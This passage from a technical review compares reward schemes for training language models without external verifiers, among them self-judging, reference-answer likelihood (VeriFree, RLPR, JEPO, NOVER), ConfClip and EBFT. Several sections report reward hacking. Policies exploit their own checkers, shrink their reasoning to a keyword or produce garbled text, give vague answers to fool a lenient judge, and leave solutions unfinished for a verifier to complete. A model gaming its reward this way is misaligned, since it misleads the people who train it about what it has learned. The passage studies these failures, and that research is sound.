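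So rewarding a model's verdict can indirectly reward likelihood, though the two aren't equivalent. None of these experiments trained a policy on the verdicts, so they don't show how much the bias would grow under optimisation.

### When self-preference is deserved

A strong model should often prefer its own answers, because they are often better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on maths, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. Eleven models compared their own answers with those of seven others. Models that solved more problems were also better judges. In maths comparisons where only one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the times it preferred its own.

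But when Qwen2.5-72B was wrong and the other model was right, it still chose its own answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because Qwen was seldom the one that was wrong. Suppose a model is right in 95 of 100 such comparisons and chooses its own answer in all 95, but also chooses it in four of the five where it is wrong. Then 95 of its 99 votes for itself are correct, even though it missed 80% of its mistakes.

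Those errors may have little to do with authorship. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that questions a model gets wrong are usually hard for it to judge too. As a control, they replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and repeated the comparison. Judges often favoured that answer too. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline.

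This is a good argument against calling the models narcissistic, but it doesn't make them better reward models. Training on a wrong answer does the same harm whether the judge approved it because it favours its own output or because it couldn't solve the problem.

More recent models can show a much larger difference in how they judge their own mistakes and others'. Pombal and colleagues asked models whether pieces of code would pass certain tests, then ran the tests. The table shows how often each model said that failing code would pass.

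| Judge | Its own failures | Unrelated models' failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38% | 2% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 20% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 17% |
| Qwen3 235B | 6% | 8% |

GPT-5 judged 97% of all the tests correctly, but it was biased toward its own code. Even on tests that it and a similarly capable model had both failed, GPT-5 was 5 to 12 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as the other model's. The gap therefore doesn't seem to be explained by stronger models making subtler mistakes. GPT-5 may have misread some problems in the same way when writing the code and when judging it. Qwen3 235B had no such bias.

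Having the model reason before it gives a verdict helps in some settings. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made models less likely to choose their own wrong answers, and that models trained for long reasoning did best. But when Roytburg and colleagues added reasoning to their controlled comparison, the results were inconsistent, and Qwen models tended to become more biased. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort didn't reduce self-preference on an instruction-following test. A judge that reasons may approve fewer wrong answers overall and still be too lenient towards its own.

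### Checking arithmetic in Countdown

The most encouraging training result comes from Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 4, 6 and 25 can make 94 as 25 × 4 − 6. He and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters on 4,000 puzzles and tested them on another 1,000. The model proposed an expression, then answered true or false when a second prompt asked whether it was correct, and that answer was used as the reward.

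They compared self-checking with two other rewards, the average log-likelihood per token and true labels from a program that calculated whether the expression was correct. Both models reached much higher accuracy with self-checking than with the likelihood reward.

He and colleagues also used the program to measure how often the self-check was correct. Its accuracy fell until around step 200, which they interpret as the policy trying to exploit the checker, then recovered and settled above 50%. The share of correct expressions rose throughout, so the policy was learning to solve the puzzles and not just to pass its own check.

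A checker that is right only slightly more than half the time can still push training in the right direction. Suppose 30% of the expressions are correct, and the checker passes 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones. It is right only 55% of the time, yet correct expressions get an average reward of 0.9 and wrong ones 0.6. But training fails if the policy finds a kind of wrong answer that passes more often than correct ones do.

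The recovery is good evidence that the checker's accuracy can drop temporarily without leading to collapse. But these runs lasted only about 500 to 600 steps, too few to rule out the late collapse that the same researchers saw with likelihood and voting rewards.

Success also depended on the prompt. One version listed four checks, and a more detailed version also told the model not to look for its own solution, to reject anything that wasn't a valid expression, and to calculate the result. The 1.7-billion-parameter base model learned only with the more detailed prompt, while the instruction-tuned version learned with both, starting above 60% accuracy and finishing above 80%. Someone without true labels would have had trouble telling which prompt was working.

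Countdown is an unusually favourable case because the checker only has to confirm that the expression uses each number once and equals the target. The check doesn't depend on how the policy found the expression, and it doesn't get harder as the policy improves. For a long proof, the checker may have to follow every step, and for an essay there may be no agreed way to check the answer.

He and colleagues classify self-checking as an external reward, arguing that checking arithmetic stays equally reliable however good the policy becomes. That is true of a program that does the arithmetic, but a language model can miscalculate or learn to approve bad answers. In Countdown, a short program checks every answer correctly, so there is little reason to ask the model instead.

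## Does scoring a known reference answer avoid the circularity?

Most questions have no short program that can check an answer, but many datasets supply a correct answer to each question. The policy can write its reasoning and then receive a reward based on the probability it gives to the supplied answer. The policy still does the scoring, but the answer it scores comes from the dataset. A policy that always answers "potato" would get a perfect score from a live likelihood reward, but it gets almost no reward under this method.

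### Exact matching without sampling an answer

Suppose the reference answer to a word problem is 6. The policy writes reasoning $z$, and the training program puts "6" where the policy's own answer would go. The policy might give that answer a probability $\pi(a^{*} \mid x, z)$ of 0.9 if the reasoning leads to 6, and 0.02 if it leads to 7.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, show how close this is to ordinary checking. If only one string counts as correct, a checker's average reward for answers sampled after the same reasoning is

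$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot \mid x,z)}\big[\mathbb{1}[a=a^{*}]\big] = \sum_{a}\pi(a \mid x,z)\,\mathbb{1}[a=a^{*}] = \pi(a^{*} \mid x,z)$$

The average of this reward over the policy's reasoning equals the policy's success rate under exact matching. The reward is also less noisy than a checker's. If the reference answer has a probability of 0.7 for a given piece of reasoning, a checker returns 1 for some sampled answers and 0 for others, with a variance of 0.21, while the probability is the same every time. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting gradient estimate never has a higher variance than the checker's.

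The network's parameters affect both the reasoning and its score $R(z)$, so the gradient has two parts:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}[R(z)] = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\pi}\big[R(z)\,\nabla\log\pi(z \mid x) + \nabla R(z)\big]$$

The first part reinforces reasoning that earns a high score. The second part cancels when a policy is rewarded for the log-likelihood of its own responses, but not here, because the scored answer comes from the dataset. It amounts to supervised learning of the reference answer:

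| Reward $R(z)$ | Second part of the gradient |
|---|---|
| $\pi(a^{*} \mid x,z)$ | $\pi(a^{*} \mid x,z)\,\nabla\log\pi(a^{*} \mid x,z)$ |
| $\log\pi(a^{*} \mid x,z)$ | $\nabla\log\pi(a^{*} \mid x,z)$ |

When the reward is the logarithm of the reference answer's probability, the policy learns that answer at full strength whatever the reasoning was. Zhou and colleagues suspect that this encourages bad reasoning, since it trains the policy to write 6 after an argument that ended in 7. If the reward is the plain probability, and that probability is 0.02, this effect is 50 times weaker. But the policy then also learns very little from questions it almost never gets right.

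### VeriFree, RLPR, JEPO and NOVER

Four methods from 2025 turn this probability into a reward. VeriFree (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses it directly. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) averages the probabilities of the answer's tokens. JEPO, introduced in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), takes a logarithm over several attempts. *NOVER* (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) ranks attempts by the perplexity of the reference answer.

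| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| VeriFree | $\pi(a^{*} \mid x,z)$ |
| RLPR | $\frac{1}{\lvert a^{*}\rvert}\sum_t \pi(a^{*}_t \mid x,z,a^{*}_{<t})$, minus the same average without reasoning, limited to between 0 and 1 |
| JEPO | $\log\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a^{*} \mid x,z_i)$, minus the same quantity without the attempt being scored |
| NOVER | Rank by $\exp\!\left(-\frac{\log\pi(a^{*} \mid x,z)}{\lvert a^{*}\rvert\,N}\right)$, where $N=\max(1,\,1+\log\lvert z\rvert)$ and lower is better |

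VeriFree's training data contained only answers shorter than seven tokens. VeriFree raised Qwen3-8B-Base's score on MMLU-Pro from 59.8% to 67.2%, compared with 65.9% for training with a separate verifier model.

RLPR averages token probabilities to handle longer answers, where one unlikely token can make their product very small. Token probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 multiply to 0.0063. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but moves the average only from 0.54 to 0.55. When Yu and colleagues used the likelihood of the whole answer instead of the average, accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, fell from 55.4% to 33.5%, below the untrained model's 41.4%. However, the average is no longer a success rate. If a ten-token answer has one decisive token with probability 0.01 and nine certain ones, its average is 0.90, although the policy would write that answer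 only 1% of the time.

In GRPO, subtracting the score without reasoning matters only because negative results are set to 0, so all reasoning that doesn't improve the score gets the same reward. Removing the subtraction lowered TheoremQA performance by 2.7 points.

Yu and colleagues also ran the ranking test directly. People marked eight responses to each question as right or wrong, and the researchers kept 50 maths and 50 general questions that had both right and wrong responses. On the general questions, a rule-based checker had a ranking accuracy of 0.61 and a trained verifier model 0.69. RLPR's reward improved on the verifier by at least 20%, and it beat the verifier even when computed with a model of 0.5 billion parameters. This is much better evidence than most self-computed scores have, because the test compares answers to the same question, but the reward was computed using the reference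 answer.

JEPO averages the reference answer's probability across attempts before taking the logarithm, so that one bad attempt doesn't nearly wipe out the credit for a good one. Suppose two attempts give the reference answer probabilities of 0.9 and 0.001. The average of the logarithms is −3.5, while the logarithm of the average is −0.80, which matches the policy's 45% chance of success. By Jensen's inequality, the average of the logarithms can never exceed the logarithm of the average. On competition maths, Tang and colleagues found that JEPO did about as well on test problems as reinforcement learning with an algebra program that recognises equivalent answers.

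NOVER's formula has the side effect of favoring longer reasoning, because its factor $N$ grows with the length of the reasoning and a larger $N$ lowers the perplexity. With natural logarithms, $N$ is 5.6 for 100 tokens of reasoning and 7.9 for 1,000. The 1,000-token attempt can therefore give the reference answer a 41% worse log-probability than the 100-token attempt and still get the same perplexity. NOVER adds a separate reward for attempts that are both shorter and better than others, which works against this effect.

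### Which version works on long answers?

In February 2026, Kwiatkowski and colleagues compared most of these rewards in the same training set-up, using Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They left out NOVER and tested RLPR's average without its other components. Two of the four datasets, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000), had short, checkable answers. The other two, Alpaca (general instructions) and NuminaProof (mathematical proofs), had long answers and no checker, with about 50,000 examples each.

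The table shows Qwen's results on MATH with 32 attempts per question. The sampled answers use a temperature of 1.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy | Perplexity of the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 16.6% | 8.92 |
| Exact-match checker | 55.9% | 55.4% | 8.25 |
| Plain probability | 56.5% | 53.3% | 5.85 |
| Average token probability | 57.4% | 47.3% | 1.97 |
| Log-probability | 56.8% | 44.2% | 1.55 |
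| Supervised, no reasoning | 18.3% | 12.0% | 1.99 |

Greedy accuracy hardly depends on the reward. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that every likelihood reward slightly beat the checker with 32 attempts, but on DeepScaleR, Qwen scored 38.3% with the checker and 37.9% with log-probability. With only two runs per setting, differences this small mean little.

Research on calibration helps explain the large gap in sampled accuracy. Log-probability is the logarithmic score, which is highest on average when a policy's probabilities match how often each answer is right, whereas plain probability is highest on average when the policy puts all its probability on the likeliest answer. If the first of two possible answers is right 60% of the time, the ideal policy under log-probability gives it a probability of 0.6. That policy is right 60% of the time with greedy decoding, but only 52% with sampling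 ($0.6^2 + 0.4^2$). Log-probability training therefore gives better-calibrated answers, but users need to decode greedily to avoid this loss of accuracy.

On long answers the rewards behave very differently. The reasoning lengths below include about five formatting tokens.

| Training | Llama, proofs: perplexity | Llama, proofs: reasoning tokens | Qwen, Alpaca: perplexity | Qwen, Alpaca: reasoning tokens |
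|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 | 4.04 | 84 |
| Plain probability | 3.62 | 470 | 3.66 | 17 |
| Average token probability | 3.05 | 9 | 2.46 | 15 |
| Log-probability | 3.04 | 9 | 2.44 | 17 |
| JEPO | 3.04 | 34 | 2.45 | 17 |
| Supervised, no reasoning | 3.04 | 5 | 2.44 | 5 |

The models learned nothing about proofs when the reward was plain probability. The untrained Llama model's average log-probability on the proofs was about −1.29 per token, which gives a 300-token proof a probability of around $10^{-168}$. Both parts of the gradient shrink with that probability. Using its logarithm as the reward instead gives −386 and makes differences between attempts large enough to learn from.

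Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that log-probability was the only reward in their comparison that did well in every setting. On long answers, though, it only matched supervised learning, and it did so by almost eliminating the reasoning. Perplexity is also a weak test here because it is nearly the same as the reward and doesn't show whether the model's proofs are correct.

### Why the reasoning disappears

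To look for the cause, Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 pieces of reasoning from the untrained Llama model for each of 100 problems. Among attempts at the same problem, longer reasoning tended to go with a lower log-probability for the reference answer. On the proofs, the correlation became slightly positive when all the attempts were pooled, but training compares attempts at the same problem, so it still pushed towards shorter reasoning.

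On MATH, reasoning under log-probability rewards also became shorter at first but later recovered, while on the long-answer datasets it never recovered. A stronger KL penalty or a penalty for short reasoning kept the reasoning long, but made the reference answers less likely. The researchers also tried first training the model to predict reference answers after its own reasoning, to get it used to seeing reasoning before an answer. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but the result was still no better than supervised learning.

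They suggest two explanations. One is that long reasoning involves many choices, so it is hard to learn which of them helped. The other is that a model writing a long answer may have enough room to work things out internally as it goes. More training may also matter. Tang and colleagues reported that JEPO eventually beat supervised learning on proofs, though this took about ten times as much training, according to Kwiatkowski and colleagues. Tang and colleagues also measured success by likelihood.

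### What the reward can still get wrong

A correct answer in different words can score badly, because probability is split among the possible wordings. If the reference is "8/5" and the reasoning arrives at "1.6", the reference may get little probability. Zhou and colleagues tested this by also training on equivalent correct answers for a set of maths problems, and accuracy improved only slightly. However, short maths answers have few equivalent forms compared with explanations. Tang and colleagues note that adding up the probabilities of all equivalent answers is usually infeasible, and recommend ordinary reinforcement learning where a good checker exists. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' comparison doesn't measure the advantage of a checker that accepts equivalent answers, because theirs also required an exact match.

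A more serious problem is that reasoning can make the reference answer more likely without supporting it. The clearest evidence from 2026 is that the reward rose as the policy stopped explaining its answers. *NOVER* reports a case in which the reasoning shrank to little more than a keyword naming the subject of the question. Knowing that a question is about chemistry makes a chemical answer easier to predict, but it doesn't show that the answer is correct. In other runs the reasoning grew into long, garbled text.

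*NOVER* argues that the policy isn't "both athlete and referee", because the reference answer comes from outside. The policy indeed doesn't choose the answer, but the failures show that it can still exploit how it measures its distance from that answer. Scoring with a slowly updated copy of the policy and adding the reward for short, effective reasoning stabilised training. Final-answer accuracy, the main measure in these experiments on short answers, wouldn't show whether the remaining reasoning is sound.

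In the same experiments, verdicts from another model were easier to exploit than NOVER's reward. On questions from the web, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 36.6% when trained with NOVER, 30.0% with a trained verifier and 3.8% with a lenient Gemini judge. With the judge, the policy learned to give vague answers. With the verifier, it sometimes wrote only the first steps of a solution, and the verifier finished the calculation and marked the answer correct.

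The reference answer may also be wrong. Zhou and colleagues took their questions from web data and used a 72-billion-parameter model to filter out poor examples, so their results depend partly on another model's judgement. If a wrong answer survives the filter, training rewards whatever reasoning leads to it. The choice of formula probably affects how much harm this does. If the policy gives a wrong reference answer a probability of 0.02, rewarding plain probability barely moves the policy toward that answer, while rewarding log-probability does so at full strength. This lets the policy learn from difficult questions when log-probability is the reward, but it also makes training more vulnerable to bad labels.

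Even a correct reference can't reinforce reasoning that the policy never writes. *NOVER* includes a test in which some questions have a false premise, such as asking what a character thought of a conversation they missed. On this test, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 23.4% after NOVER training and 29.7% after supervised learning, which could teach it directly to reject such questions.

### Confidence as a weight on correctness

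Another option is to let a checker decide whether an answer is right and use likelihood only to adjust the size of the reward. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CONFCLIP*, score a response by its length-averaged likelihood:

$$s = \pi(y \mid x)^{1/\lvert y\rvert}$$

A correct response gets a reward of $s$, the model's confidence in it, and a wrong one gets $-s$, so confident mistakes get the largest penalty. The score is computed over the whole response because the reasoning has usually determined the final answer before the model writes it.

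Without a limit on $s$, this reward can favour wrong answers. Suppose one correct response has a confidence of 0.5 and three wrong ones have 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The rewards are 0.5, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.1, and GRPO gives the wrong response with a confidence of 0.1 a positive advantage of 0.42. In an experiment without the limit, the policy soon produced only wrong answers, with extremely low confidence. ConfClip prevents this by keeping $s$ between 0.8 and 1. The rewards become 0.8, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.8, so every wrong answer has a negative advantage. If all the responses are wrong, the least confident can still get a positive advantage, but lowering confidence below 0.8 brings no further benefit.

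ConfClip improved only slightly on ordinary GRPO. Qwen2.5-3B scored 64.3% on MATH with ConfClip and 63.1% with GRPO. The 7-billion-parameter version gained 0.9 points on MATH and 3.0 on school maths, but lost 0.2 on MMLU-Pro. Likelihood does little harm here because the checker keeps the rewards for right and wrong answers at least 1.6 apart.

### Matching features instead of words

Energy-Based Fine-Tuning (EBFT), which Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, keeps the reference text but drops likelihood from the reward. A frozen copy of the starting model reads each sampled continuation and the reference continuation, and the method takes the hidden representations from three of its layers as features, written $\phi$. In its basic form, the reward for sample $y_j$ out of $n$ is

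$$r_j = 2\,\langle\phi(y_j),\phi(y^{*})\rangle - \frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{i\neq j}\langle\phi(y_j),\phi(y_i)\rangle$$

The first term rewards similarity to the reference text $y^{*}$, and the second penalises similarity to the policy's other samples. If the training data continue a prompt in two ways equally often, the best policy writes each half the time. A paraphrase can earn a good reward if its features resemble those of the reference, much as it can with an explicit reward model.

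The name refers to the best policy under a KL penalty. That policy is an energy-based model in which a weighted sum of features replaces the reward. The experiments did not include the penalty.

Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on programming questions and compared each method's best results on coding tests.

| Training | Greedy accuracy | At least one success in 16 attempts | Loss on held-out text |
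|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Supervised | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Rewards from unit tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| EBFT | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

EBFT matched training on unit tests without running any code, and predicted held-out text better than supervised learning did. With raw code that had no tests, its greedy accuracy was 54.8%, compared with 50.4% for supervised learning.

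It isn't clear how much the features depend on meaning. A feature network with random weights made the results only modestly worse, and a larger pretrained one didn't improve them. Training also used continuations of only eight tokens, far shorter than the reasoning that the other methods reward.
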